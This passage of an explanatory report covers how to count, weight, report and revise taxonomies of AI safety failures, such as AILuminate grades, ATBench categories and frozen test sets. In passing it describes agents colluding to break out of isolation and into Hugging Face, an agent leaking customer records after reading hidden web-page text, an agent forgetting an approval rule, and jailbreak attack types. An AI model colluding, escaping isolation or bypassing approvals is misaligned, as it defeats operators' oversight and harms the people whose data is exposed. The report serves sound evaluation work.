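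None of the 40 benchmarks tests this. Seven cover memory, but the six devoted to it all study attacks, such as planting false information in an agent's records. The broad category "memory" hid the gap, which was found only because someone reported what had happened. ATBench's categories would hide it too, because an annotator would probably choose "inherent agent or model failure" and "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", both of which already contain many other cases. The company could add "lost instruction" as a finer category under the first and write tests in which the approval rule comes early in a very long task.

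Incident records are also incomplete, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. They can't include harm from a capability that agents don't yet have.

Open-ended red-teaming can find some of these failures before they cause damage. Testers receive a copy of the system and a broad goal, such as getting the office agent to do something its owner would regret, but no list of risks. They should see the taxonomy only after testing, for the same reason that annotators should describe an odd incident before looking at the categories.

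Yu and colleagues recommend widening the search by using software to rewrite prompts into ever more complex variants, having language models write new tests, and running simulations with many agents, which can reveal behaviour such as herding that no single agent shows. They also suggest grouping a model's outputs by similarity instead of by existing labels. In one study they cite, prompts under one label, "violent wrongdoing", fell into separate groups, including practical planning and fictional role-play, which may need different defences.

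Red-teaming works well for showing that a failure is possible, but testers look for failures on purpose, so their results are a poor measure of how common those failures are. If they find nothing in a week, that is also weak evidence of safety, since another team might have tried something else. Red-team findings are most useful as candidates for new categories. Each time the company adds a category, its coverage figure will fall until it has written tests for that category, so managers who set a coverage target will give their staff a reason not to look for new ones.

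## Adding up and reporting results without double counting

Evaluators have to reduce hundreds of labelled results to a few figures that managers can compare. If some tests appear under more than one heading, counting them more than once can reverse the ranking of two models.

### How overlap reverses a ranking

Suppose the company is choosing between two models for its office agent and tests both on the same 100 cases. It still uses three headings from its old flat list: privacy, prompt injection and hate speech. Thirty cases contain a request for customer records in hidden text, so they belong under both privacy and prompt injection. Another 10 involve only privacy, 10 involve only prompt injection and 50 involve hate speech.

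Model A fails 15 of the 30 cases with two headings, and 5 of the hate speech cases. Model B fails 25 hate speech cases and no others.

| | Cases | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 40 | 15 (37.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Prompt injection | 40 | 15 (37.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Hate speech | 50 | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| Average of the three percentages | | 28.3% | 16.7% |
| Distinct cases | 100 | 20 (20%) | 25 (25%) |

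Model A fails fewer cases, but model B has the lower average failure rate across categories. If the company merges privacy and injection into one category of 50 cases, A fails 30% of that category and 10% of hate speech, for an average of 20%. B fails 0% and 50%, for an average of 25%, so A now has the lower average.

The overlap acts as a hidden weight. In an average over K categories, each case has a weight of

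w = (1/K) × Σ 1/n,

where the sum runs over the categories the case belongs to and n is the number of cases in each. A case with both labels has a weight of (1/3) × (1/40 + 1/40) = 1/60, while a hate speech case has a weight of (1/3) × (1/50) = 1/150. One failure of the first kind therefore costs a model as much as two and a half of the second. The 30 double-labelled cases make up half the score, although they are only 30% of the tests.

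That ratio came from the wording of the list, not from a decision by anyone at the company, and adding another heading would change it again. If someone added "data leaks" and filed the same 30 cases there too, A's average would rise to 33.8% and B's would fall to 12.5%, even though both models' answers stayed the same.

### Overlaps, added facets and near-duplicates

Moving privacy and injection into separate facets removes the overlap in this example, but categories can also overlap within one facet. The company lets an incident have several harm labels, for the reasons given earlier. Suppose 40 failures harmed privacy and 25 cost somebody money. The number of failures that did either is

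|P ∪ F| = |P| + |F| − |P ∩ F|.

If 15 failures did both, there were 40 + 25 − 15 = 50 distinct failures. A reader who sees only the two totals can't tell whether there were 40 failures, 65 or something in between, so the company should publish the number of distinct failures beside them.

Adding totals across facets causes a different error, even when no categories overlap within a facet. Li and colleagues labelled each of ATBench's 497 unsafe trajectories once in each of three facets. Each facet's counts add up to 497, but a chart of all 32 categories contains 1,491 labels. Percentages calculated from that larger total are a third of their correct value, so a harm that occurred in every unsafe trajectory would appear as 33%.

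Near-duplicate tests are harder to spot because each has its own case number. Suppose the company rewords one malicious web page ten times and files five versions under privacy and five under financial harm. An agent that falls for the trick could fail all ten, and the report would seem to show weaknesses in two areas. The company can prevent this by giving the ten versions a shared family number, averaging the results within the family and counting the family once.

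Whole benchmarks can duplicate each other too. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, using a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' underlying traits from the pattern of their answers. Three traits explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is and how it handles harm that depends on context. If five of eight benchmarks mainly measured how strictly a model refuses, an average of all eight would give that trait more than half the weight.

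Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough for several of the benchmarks, which cut the cost of testing by 97% to 99%. But a correlation between two tests doesn't prove they measure the same thing. The scores may correlate because developers who guard against one danger also guard against another, and the next model could fail to follow this pattern. Since some agent benchmarks rank models quite differently, the company should check how its own tests correlate before it drops any.

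### Choosing what to count

Evaluators can handle overlap between labels by counting distinct cases, splitting each case among its labels, reporting each facet separately, or publishing explicit weights. These methods measure different things, and they don't all give the same model the best result.

| Method | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each case once | What share of these tests does the model fail? | 20% | 25% |
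| Split each case equally among its labels | How do the failures divide among the headings? | Privacy 7.5, injection 7.5, hate speech 5 | Hate speech 25 |
| Report source and harm separately | Where does the model fail? | Injection 37.5%, no injection 8.3%; privacy 37.5%, hate speech 10%, other harm 0% | Injection 0%, no injection 41.7%; privacy 0%, hate speech 50%, other harm 0% |
| Weight injection and privacy cases at 80%, hate speech at 20% | Which model suits a job with these priorities? | 26% | 10% |

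A count of distinct cases is the best default for a headline figure because anyone can check it, but it still depends on the mix of tests. If the company has 50 hate speech cases only because it found them in an old test set, they will determine half the result. The figure also doesn't predict how often the agent will fail at work, where it may rarely encounter hate speech.

Splitting a case suits a chart whose parts have to add up to the whole. Each double-labelled case counts as half a case under privacy and half under injection, so the three headings contain 25, 25 and 50 cases, and A's failures add up to 20. But the half-cases would mislead the data-breach officer, because model A exposed customer records 15 times, not 7.5. Splitting works only if the company adds the fractions. If it converts them into percentages first and averages the three, A's failure rates of 30% for privacy, 30%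 for injection and 10% for hate speech average 23.3%, against 16.7% for B, which reverses the ranking again.

Separate reports for source and harm are the most useful to the people who have to fix the models, although they don't produce an overall winner. They show that model A needs protection against hidden text and that model B needs better handling of hate speech.

Explicit weights are appropriate when the company has to choose one model. With 80% of the weight on the merged injection and privacy category, A scores 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% and B scores 0.2 × 50% = 10%, so B is the better choice for an office agent with these priorities. B also did better on the original average, but only because of how the headings were written.

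Managers may disagree about the weights, so it helps to publish the weight at which the ranking changes. Model A ranks higher only if hate speech has a weight of more than 3/7, or about 43%. Managers who would set it anywhere between 10% and 40% don't need to agree on an exact figure, because they would all choose B.

Public indexes need the same information. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines five evaluations. It averages how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals.

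The exact weight matters as well as its direction. Suppose one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while another refuses 90% and answers 95%. In a weighted average of the two rates, the first model scores higher only if refusing harmful requests gets more than about 74% of the weight.

A category that an index leaves out has a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis published its index with a taxonomy of five risk areas, but the index begins with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons and child abuse. It leaves data protection and malicious tool calls for later versions. That is a reasonable place to start, but a company could learn little from a good score about whether its agent will leak customer records.

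### AILuminate's hazards and grades

AILuminate, a benchmark run by the non-profit consortium MLCommons, tests how chatbots respond to dangerous or undesirable requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and specialised advice. It avoids most double counting by assigning each prompt to only one category.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the official test, which has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. A response is a violation if it breaks the rules for any hazard, and annotators don't have to decide which one. The overall score is the share of responses that are violations, so a response that is both hateful and violent counts once.

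Because every hazard has the same number of prompts, each also counts for one-twelfth of the overall score. This is much clearer than a weight that depends on overlaps, but it is still a choice, and it gives defamation the same weight as chemical and biological weapons.

The scores for individual hazards are less exact because they classify each violation by the prompt's category. If a defamation prompt leads a model to help with a crime, the violation counts under defamation. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later versions could identify the hazard in the response. That would make the hazard scores more accurate, but a response could then count under two hazards. The overall score should still count it once.

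Other benchmarks also reduce several labels to one. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) combined existing collections of harmful prompts to test Arabic language models, using AILuminate's categories. One collection had rated each prompt for several harms, and *SalamahBench* kept only the highest-rated one. A prompt rated slightly higher for violence than for hate would therefore not count toward the hate total. Another collection had mixed kinds of harm with styles of attack, and 10 of its 14 categories ended up under "Others".

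AILuminate converts its scores into grades. A model is Excellent if no more than 0.1% of its responses are violations. Otherwise, the grade depends on the model's violation rate divided by that of a reference system:

| Grade | Ratio to the reference system |
|---|---|
| Very Good | 0.5 or less |
| Good | More than 0.5 and less than 1.5 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 and less than 3 |
| Poor | 3 or more |

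A good overall grade can hide a poor result for one hazard. Suppose the reference system violates the rules in 2% of responses for every hazard, and a model is tested on 1,000 responses for each of twelve hazards. If the model violates the rules in 1% of responses for eleven hazards and 12% for privacy, it has 110 + 120 = 230 violations in 12,000 responses, or 1.9%. Its overall rate is 0.96 times the reference system's, which is graded Good, but its privacy rate is 6 times the reference system's, which is graded Poor. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, and a company that handles customer records needs to check the one for privacy.

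MLCommons (2026) plans to condense the results into a risk label for decision-makers and non-specialists. The label would be more useful if it showed the worst hazard grade beside the overall one. In this example, it could read "Good overall, Poor on privacy".

Version 1.4, the current version of AILuminate's assessment standard, keeps the 12 hazards but changes how evaluators judge a response. They rate it from 0 to 2 on both legitimisation (treating the harmful behaviour as acceptable) and enablement (giving information that makes the behaviour easier). For most hazards, a response that scores 2 on either scale or both counts as one violation. Privacy and sexual content use enablement alone, while specialised advice has its own rule about disclaimers.

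*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used this standard and the same grade bands to test eight open-weight models. It left out specialised advice and used 24 prompts for each of the other 11 hazards. The models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of their jailbreak versions. Both figures equal the simple average of the 11 hazard rates, because the hazards have equal weight and don't overlap. Averaging by category and counting by case can therefore give the same answer, but only if the test is designed that way.

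These percentages are rough. Compared with human labels, the researchers' automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. The first error rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because all the measured rates of unsafe responses would then be at least 37.9%. Maple and colleagues expect that comparing models with a reference system will cancel errors that affect every model equally, but errors that vary by hazard or by model will remain.

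### Incidents with several harms in MIT's tracker

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to rate each incident on 13 kinds of harm, rather than assigning it one main harm. The incident reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Each rating has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. If criminals used the leaked customer list to steal somebody's savings, the incident could be rated high for both financial loss and psychological harm.

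This arrangement works well for finding every incident with a serious financial loss. The tracker includes a warning that its counts overlap across categories, so they are unsuitable for a pie chart. If 300 incidents caused serious financial loss and 200 caused serious psychological harm, the number of distinct incidents could be anywhere from 300 to 500.

The lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so a large number of negligible ratings for physical harm doesn't mean many people had minor injuries. A count of all ratings would be even less informative, because it would be 13 times the number of incidents.

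Averaging an incident's ratings could also obscure a catastrophic harm. Suppose negligible is worth 1 point and catastrophic 5. An incident that is catastrophic in one category and negligible in the other twelve totals 17 points, an average of 1.31. An incident at the second level in five categories and negligible in the other eight totals 18 points, an average of 1.38, and would appear to be worse. A better summary would give the number of distinct incidents that reached a serious level in any category, then a separate count for each harm.

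### A dangerous cell behind reassuring totals

A company that counts every failure once and keeps its facets separate can still miss its worst problem. Suppose it runs 400 tests on the office agent and labels each test by risk source and by the information the agent can reach.

| | Only public information within reach | Customer records within reach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a web page | 2 of 180 (1%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |
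| Malicious user | 0 of 20 (0%) | 2 of 180 (1%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| Total | 2 of 200 (1%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |

The agent failed 60% of the tests in which it read hidden text and could also reach customer records, but a report with one table for sources and another for access would show no figure above 7%. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 20 such tests, and the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Even a 39% failure rate is high enough that the company should not use the agent this way.

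A balanced test set can also hide the problem, although the uneven numbers of tests make it easier to miss here. In ATBench's taxonomy, each pair of a source and a failure mode covers ten harms. If the tests are spread evenly across those harms, a 60% failure rate for one of them adds only 6 percentage points to the pair's rate.

A table of 1,120 cells is too long for most readers, so the company needs a rule for choosing which cells to show. It could list every cell with at least 20 tests and a failure rate of 15% or more. Some cells will meet this rule by chance. If an agent's true failure rate were 4% everywhere, about four in every 100 cells with 20 tests would still have three or more failures, though chance could not plausibly explain 12 failures in one cell. The company should therefore retest the listed cells with new cases before it redesigns anything.

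It also helps to show how far each category departs from the overall result. Abdelnasser and colleagues do this when they compare prompts in formal Arabic with the same prompts in five regional varieties. They calculate the change in a model's average failure rate, then how much the change in each category differs from it. If failures in Egyptian Arabic rise by 2 points overall but by 12 points for privacy, privacy deviates by 10 points. This shows readers that privacy needs attention even though the average has hardly changed.

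Sometimes there are good reasons not to publish detailed results. Maple and colleagues report each model's overall result and each hazard's result across all the models, but they withhold the results for each model on each hazard because they don't yet have reliable margins of error for them and some could help attackers. With 24 prompts per hazard, the uncertainty from sampling alone could be as much as 20 percentage points for the plain prompts. A company that wants to use one of the models will have to test it on the hazards it cares about.

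### Which facet comes first

A report has to present its figures in some order. Ranganathan's Colon Classification always puts a book's main subject first and its place and time last. His number for the study of tuberculosis of the lungs in India in 1950 therefore has the lungs near the beginning and India and 1950 at the end. This order keeps medical books about the lungs together but scatters medical books about India across the shelves.

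The same happens in a report on AI failures. Suppose the company has 60 failures, of which 36 harmed privacy. Hidden text caused 14 of the 36, users caused 12 and the agent's own mistakes caused 10. A report arranged by source splits the privacy failures among three chapters, with at most 14 in each. A manager could read the whole report without realising that most of the failures harmed privacy. A report arranged by harm makes this obvious, but the engineer who filters web pages then has to search every chapter for failures caused by hidden text.

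The jailbreak results look different when grouped by hazard than when grouped by type of attack. Rates of unsafe responses under attack are fairly even across hazards, from 14.78% to 22.66%, but range from 12.0% to 35.7% across types of attack, with role-play and templates at the top. Violent crimes had the largest increase, from 1.56% on plain prompts to 16.67% under attack, which is visible only when the results are grouped by hazard. A developer should start with the attack results to decide which attacks to defend against first, and with the hazard results to decide which subjects need extra protection.

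Under Ranganathan's wall-picture principle for ordering facets, an idea comes after any idea it depends on, just as a picture needs a wall to hang on. For an agent's failures, this would put the source first, then the unsafe action, then the harm. That order suits explaining a single incident, but readers of a summary usually have a particular decision to make, so the facet closest to that decision should come first.

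For the decision about unapproved email, the company's report should first show whether an employee had approved the action, then the harm and the source. The data-breach officer's copy can start with harm, and the engineer's with source. Each copy should give the total of 60 distinct failures at the top, so that nobody who receives two copies thinks there were 120.

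## Revising the taxonomy and keeping results comparable

A year later, someone at the company will compare the report on 60 failures with a new one to see whether the office agent has become safer. By then the agent may have new tools, and the taxonomy may have new categories. The taxonomy has to change to cover new dangers, but every change makes old and new results harder to compare.

### Signs that a taxonomy needs revision

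The most visible sign that the taxonomy needs revising is a growing "other" category. But a rise from 4 incidents in 100 to 7 could easily be chance, so the company should rely more on the annotators' descriptions than on the count.

Falling agreement among annotators is harder to interpret, because either the incidents or the annotators may have changed. The company can tell which by keeping 50 old cases with settled labels and mixing a few of them into each month's work. If annotators still label the old cases correctly but disagree about new ones, the incidents have probably changed and the categories need revising. If they get the old cases wrong too, the annotators probably need training.

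Some incidents fit a category badly without triggering either warning sign. For example, when an agent forgets an approval rule during a long task, annotators already have a category that seems to fit. The engineers who fix the failures are more likely to notice the poor fit. If half the incidents in a category need a different fix from the rest, the category should probably be split in two.

Teams should review a taxonomy when a system gains new abilities, before anything goes wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A team that underestimates a new model will likewise leave its taxonomy out of date. The company using the agent should therefore review the categories before it replaces the model or connects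 the agent to its bank, starting with the combinations it once marked as impossible.

A category's tests may also stop helping the company choose between models because every candidate passes all of them. That is usually a reason to write harder tests and keep the category. For example, a team that dropped indirect prompt injection after seeing only InjecAgent's near-perfect scores would have missed the failures that AgentDojo found.

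### What each change does to old records

| Change | Example | Effect on old records |
|---|---|---|
| Add a category | "Lost instruction", for an agent that forgets a rule | Some old cases belong in it, and annotators have to look for them in "other" and in neighbouring categories |
| Sharpen a definition | "Tool misuse" now includes sending any record to someone not entitled to it | The name stays the same, but cases near the boundary may move |
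| Split a category | "Privacy" becomes "customers' privacy" and "employees' privacy" | The old total is still valid, but finding the parts means rereading the cases |
| Merge categories | "Improper use" and "malicious use" become "misuse" | The old counts add up to the new one, if each case had only one of the labels |
| Retire a category | "Inefficient execution" | The old labels stay, and later reports show a blank instead of a zero |
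| Add a facet | Whether the agent was working alone | All the old labels stay, and the new column is empty until someone fills it |

Cimino's requirements for medical vocabularies include rules for changing them. A category's meaning must never change once people have used it. The builder may improve its name or mark it inactive, but should not delete it or reuse its code.

Cimino's example is "non-A, non-B hepatitis", a diagnosis doctors used before anyone had identified the hepatitis C virus. Renaming the old category "hepatitis C" would be a mistake, because nobody can be sure that every patient with the old diagnosis had that virus. The company could make the same mistake if its first taxonomy had a single category for prompt injection and nearly all the cases came from web pages. Renaming that category "indirect prompt injection" would mislabel the few cases that came from users' own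 messages. It is better to retire the old category, add two new ones and reread the cases.

Cimino also wants codes that carry no meaning. The MIT AI Risk Repository gives risks from interactions between AI systems the code 7.6, because the category belongs to the seventh domain. If the MIT team moved the category to another domain, the code would have to change or would become misleading. An arbitrary code such as R0412 avoids this problem.

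A subject can also change while its name stays the same. In *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (2012), Joseph Tennis traced eugenics through successive editions of the Dewey Decimal Classification. Early editions treated it as a biological science, and later ones moved it elsewhere. Books on eugenics could therefore be on different shelves depending on when a library catalogued them, and the newer heading didn't mean quite the same thing as the older one.

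"Indirect prompt injection" has had a similar history. When models could only write text, hidden instructions in a web page might make a chatbot give a silly or dishonest answer. In the office agent's case, they led to a leak of customer records. Both incidents fit the same definition, but readers would learn little about whether the danger had grown by comparing failure rates from the two periods. The company can help later readers by keeping a few typical cases from each year beside the definition.

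Sometimes a name changes for reasons unrelated to the subject. In September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). "Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, so it now has two meanings, which breaks Cimino's rule that a term should have only one. A company that uses federal guidance should record "SI agent" as another name for "AI agent" and keep its own categories unchanged.

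### New categories within the same facets

*AgentDoG 1.5*, from May 2026, shows how a team can revise a taxonomy without starting again. The Shanghai laboratory had written ATBench's categories for general tool-using agents, and found that they didn't cover the particular risks of two newer kinds. OpenClaw agents keep information between sessions, use plug-ins and send messages through several channels. Codex agents write software, run commands and change files. The laboratory changed only the categories, and kept the three facets (source, failure and harm) and the use of one primary label in each.

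The additions for OpenClaw include contaminated memory, bypassed approval steps and messages sent through the wrong channel. They also include a new harm category for legal, compliance and audit problems. The additions for Codex include malicious instructions in a project's files, compromised software packages and destructive changes to the workspace. Without these categories, annotators would have had to use the closest existing ones, which could have been misleading.

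The laboratory made other categories more specific to fit the new settings. For a coding agent, the existing category "Failure to validate tool outputs" now includes test results and build logs. "Unauthorised disclosure" now covers credentials in a project's files as well as secrets revealed in conversation. Keeping the old categories also allows a model trained on general agents to apply what it has learned to the new settings.

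The laboratory then built a benchmark of 500 trajectories for each kind of agent. The OpenClaw benchmark has 296 unsafe trajectories and the Codex benchmark has 250. *AgentDoG 1.5* argues that results remain comparable by source, failure and harm because every benchmark uses the same three questions. This lets a developer check whether a model identifies risk sources in all three settings, but the scores aren't on the same scale. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time with 8 equally common sources and 8.3% with 12, and the trajectories also differ in difficulty.

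Comparing individual categories across versions takes more care. In the original ATBench, an annotator would probably have labelled bypassing an approval step as "unconfirmed or over-privileged action". Once "approval bypass" is a separate category, the older category will contain fewer cases even if agents behave as before.

The company can prevent this by making each new category a subdivision of an old one wherever it fits. "Approval bypass" could go under "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", and a more precise definition for coding agents could go under the general one. Anyone who needs the old total can then add up the subdivisions. A danger that fits under no existing category, such as contaminated memory, would still need a new top-level category.

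### When many agents act together

Adding categories works as long as a new danger fits as a new category within an existing facet. A harder case is the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. During an OpenAI evaluation, many agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated and acted together.

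Suppose one agent finds a weakness in an outside system, another writes code to exploit it, and a hundred more run the code. An evaluator who labels each trajectory separately will count this one attack on one victim as about a hundred break-ins. The trajectory of the agent that found the weakness may look harmless, because looking for weaknesses was part of its task.

The risk source is also hard to classify. An agent that joined after reading another agent's message was responding to outside text, but if that message was neither malicious nor false, it doesn't fit ATBench's definitions of an injection or unreliable information. That leaves "inherent agent or model failure". An analyst would then see a hundred internal failures that look unrelated, with nothing to show that messages connected them.

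The inflated count comes from the unit of classification, so the company can fix it by labelling the whole episode once and linking the agents' trajectories to it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) takes this approach. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which "one or more" agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or controls, so a hundred agents acting together can produce one incident. The definition excludes actions directed by an attacker, so the company would have to record cases like the office agent's leak separately.

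The taxonomy has no place to record the connection between the agents, so it needs a new facet. This facet could record how the agent was working, with three values: alone, with other agents as planned, or with other agents in an unplanned way. Any of these can combine with any source, failure or harm. If the company instead added "collusion" to the list of failure modes, annotators would have to choose between collusion and whatever the agents did together, such as unauthorised disclosure.

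A new facet is usually blank in the old records, but this one would be easy to fill in. The company had only one agent until now, so it can label every old incident "alone" without rereading any of them.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative added a subdomain for multi-agent risks to its *AI Risk Repository*. It covers risks such as conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security vulnerabilities. The repository also has a subdomain for security vulnerabilities and attacks, so a paper about agents that pass malicious instructions to one another could go in either. If coders file it under multi-agent risks, the security total will be lower than under the old scheme.

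As with "malicious actors", this is a reasonable choice for browsing a library of published risks. Anyone who wants to chart the growth of interest in multi-agent risks should first check whether coders went back through the older entries. If they didn't, the chart might show that interest starting only when the category was added.

### Revisions by OpenAI and NIST

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. The first version appeared in December 2023, and version 2, from April 2025, reduced the tracked categories from four to three.

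| 2023 category | Closest 2025 category | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | The subject is the same, but OpenAI redefined the danger levels |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical | Radiological and nuclear threats are no longer in a tracked category |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement | The two overlap only partly |
| Persuasion | None | OpenAI stopped tracking it under this framework |

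OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* also introduced research categories for capabilities the company wanted to study before deciding whether to track them. This is a useful compromise between ignoring a possible danger and giving it a full set of thresholds.

Recent OpenAI models have no persuasion rating because OpenAI's framework no longer has a persuasion category, so the missing rating doesn't show that the models are bad at persuading people. The EU's Code of Practice does cover a related risk, harmful manipulation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026). Two frameworks with different categories can serve different purposes, but someone has to track how the categories correspond.

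Version 2 already had a category for at least one later development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model named Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI could use that level without redefining anything. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that version 2 did not yet specify what the company would do at the Critical level. A builder who creates a category for something that hasn't happened should also decide what to do when it does.

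OpenAI had already decided that the framework needed more work. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra as reasons for a broader approach. The next revision is meant to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment, and to reflect the environments in which models operate. In the terms used for the office agent, this adds a question about access and circumstances to a framework that is mostly about what a model can do.

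Agent security has grown from a single item into a large part of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. According to the OECD, the 2025 edition listed the security of AI agents as one item under generative AI, alongside prompt injection, supply-chain attacks and misuse. NIST (2026) published a new draft on 9 November that focuses on agents and gives attacks on them their own index. An old reference to "agent security" could therefore now correspond to many entries.

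The index should make such references easier to update. Vassilev, a co-author, explained that the 2025 edition introduced it so that others could refer precisely to particular attacks and defences. But the page for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the new edition has moved from the "AI 100-2" series to "SP 2400-102", so anyone who searches by the old number could miss it. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, and the company should wait for the final version before it adds the entry codes to its records.

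### Adding a thirteenth category

Suppose the company tests its agent in twelve categories and the average failure rate is 10%. It then adds a thirteenth category, in which the agent fails half the tests. The new average is

(12 × 10% + 50%) / 13 ≈ 13.1%.

A chart of the average failure rate would show the agent getting worse even though it hasn't changed. The effect can also hide an improvement. If a new model lowers the average in the original twelve categories from 10% to 8% but fails 50% of the tests in the thirteenth, its overall average is 11.2%, which looks worse than the old model's 10%.

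The company should therefore report the original twelve separately from the full set. If it still has access to the old model, it should also run that model on the new category. Suppose the old model fails 60% of those tests:

| | Original twelve | Thirteenth | All thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 60% | 13.8% |
| New model | 8% | 50% | 11.2% |

The new model is better on both parts, and the averages now agree.

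The company can report results for an emerging category from the first day but keep it out of the average until annotators agree on its boundaries. Eticas, the auditing firm, marks each entry in its taxonomy as "established" or "emerging", depending on how settled its definition and tests are. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its small safety filter is based on AILuminate's twelve hazards and leaves out a thirteenth, on elections, because its definition was still unstable.

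### Frozen core sets

The best protection against misleading trends is a frozen core set, a fixed collection of test cases that the company runs on every version of the agent. The company also freezes the labels and scoring rules. New categories and tests go into a separate set that can change freely.

Using the same cases also makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose the old model fails 100 of 1,000 core cases and the new one fails 80. If each model had been tested on a different random set of 1,000 cases, the margin of error for the difference would be about 2.5 percentage points, so a drop of 2 points could be due to chance. With the same 1,000 cases, the company can look at only the cases where the two models' results differ. If the new model passed 35 cases that the old one failed, and failed 15 that the old one passed, chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1%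 of the time.

A frozen test set becomes less useful over time, however, because developers may train on published cases, attackers find new tricks, and eventually every model may pass. The company should keep the cases private and replace some of them from time to time. At each replacement, it should run the old and new sets on the same model, so that readers can see how much of any jump in scores comes from the change in tests.

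The scoring has to stay fixed as well. For example, an operator who lowered the reporting threshold in da Cruz Filho and colleagues' filter from 0.5 to 0.4 could raise the number of reported violations without any change in the text. If the company has to change its judge or its thresholds, it should rescore the stored outputs from earlier models.

### Version numbers and relabelling

Evaluators should publish every figure with the version of the taxonomy and test set they used. Eticas gives its taxonomy three-part version numbers like those used for software, such as 1.4.0. The first part changes when a revision breaks existing identifiers, the second when it adds categories or links to other frameworks, and the third when it refines definitions. The firm also keeps retired entries in its internal version.

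People who cite the taxonomy can use this system to check whether a reference will still work. It is less useful for people who count failures, because refining the definition of tool misuse could change the category of 40 old cases, while adding a category for a rare danger might change none.

An evaluation team should change the first number of the taxonomy's version whenever a revision could move an existing case from one category to another. It could change the second number for a new facet and the third for a corrected spelling or a clearer example. The team could then plot results with the same first number on one chart, provided that the tests and scoring were also the same. Most revisions worth making would change the first number, so the team should collect them and make them together, perhaps once a year.

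After a major revision, the company can relabel its old cases if it has kept the full trajectories. Relabeling 60 failures might take a day or two. If there are thousands, the company can relabel a random sample and estimate the rest. Suppose 400 old cases are labeled "tool misuse", and annotators reread a random 100 of them under the new definitions. If 30 of the 100 move to a different category, about 120 of the 400 probably should (95% interval: roughly 84 to 156).

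The same people should label the sample under both versions, without seeing the old labels. Otherwise the company can't tell how much of the change comes from the definitions and how much from new staff. When the United States moved from the ninth edition of the ICD to the tenth, health statisticians classified a large set of deaths from 1996 under both. Anderson and colleagues report in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (2001) that about 30% fewer of those deaths were attributed to influenza and pneumonia under the tenth edition.

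### Crosswalks between versions

When relabelling is impossible, the company can use a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy or version to those of another. Each row should state how the two categories are related, because the relation determines what the company can infer about a new category from an old count.

| The old category is ... | Example | What the old count shows |
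|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | "Financial harm" to "financial harm", with the same definition | The new count |
| Narrower than the new one | "Hidden text in a web page" to "indirect prompt injection" | A minimum for the new count |
| Broader than the new one | "Prompt injection" to "indirect prompt injection" | A maximum for the new count |
| Partly overlapping | "Tool misuse" to "action without approval" | Very little by itself |

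A crosswalk can be misleading if it doesn't show how closely the linked categories match. The public edition of the Eticas taxonomy links its categories to other frameworks, but only the internal edition includes how closely they match. A reader of the public edition can see that two categories are related but can't safely transfer a count from one to the other.

Splitting a category shows how much a crosswalk can leave unknown. Suppose an old category had 20 failures in 200 cases, and the new taxonomy divides those cases into groups of 120 and 80. The old record doesn't show which group the failures belong to. If F is the number of failures and the groups have n₁ and n₂ cases, the number of failures in the first group, f₁, must satisfy

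max(0, F − n₂) ≤ f₁ ≤ min(F, n₁).

Here f₁ could be anything from 0 to 20, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 0% to 16.7% in the first group and from 0% to 25% in the second. Reporting 10% for both would be a guess. The company already knows the sizes of the groups, so it needs to reread only the 20 failures, not the 180 passes, to get the exact rates.

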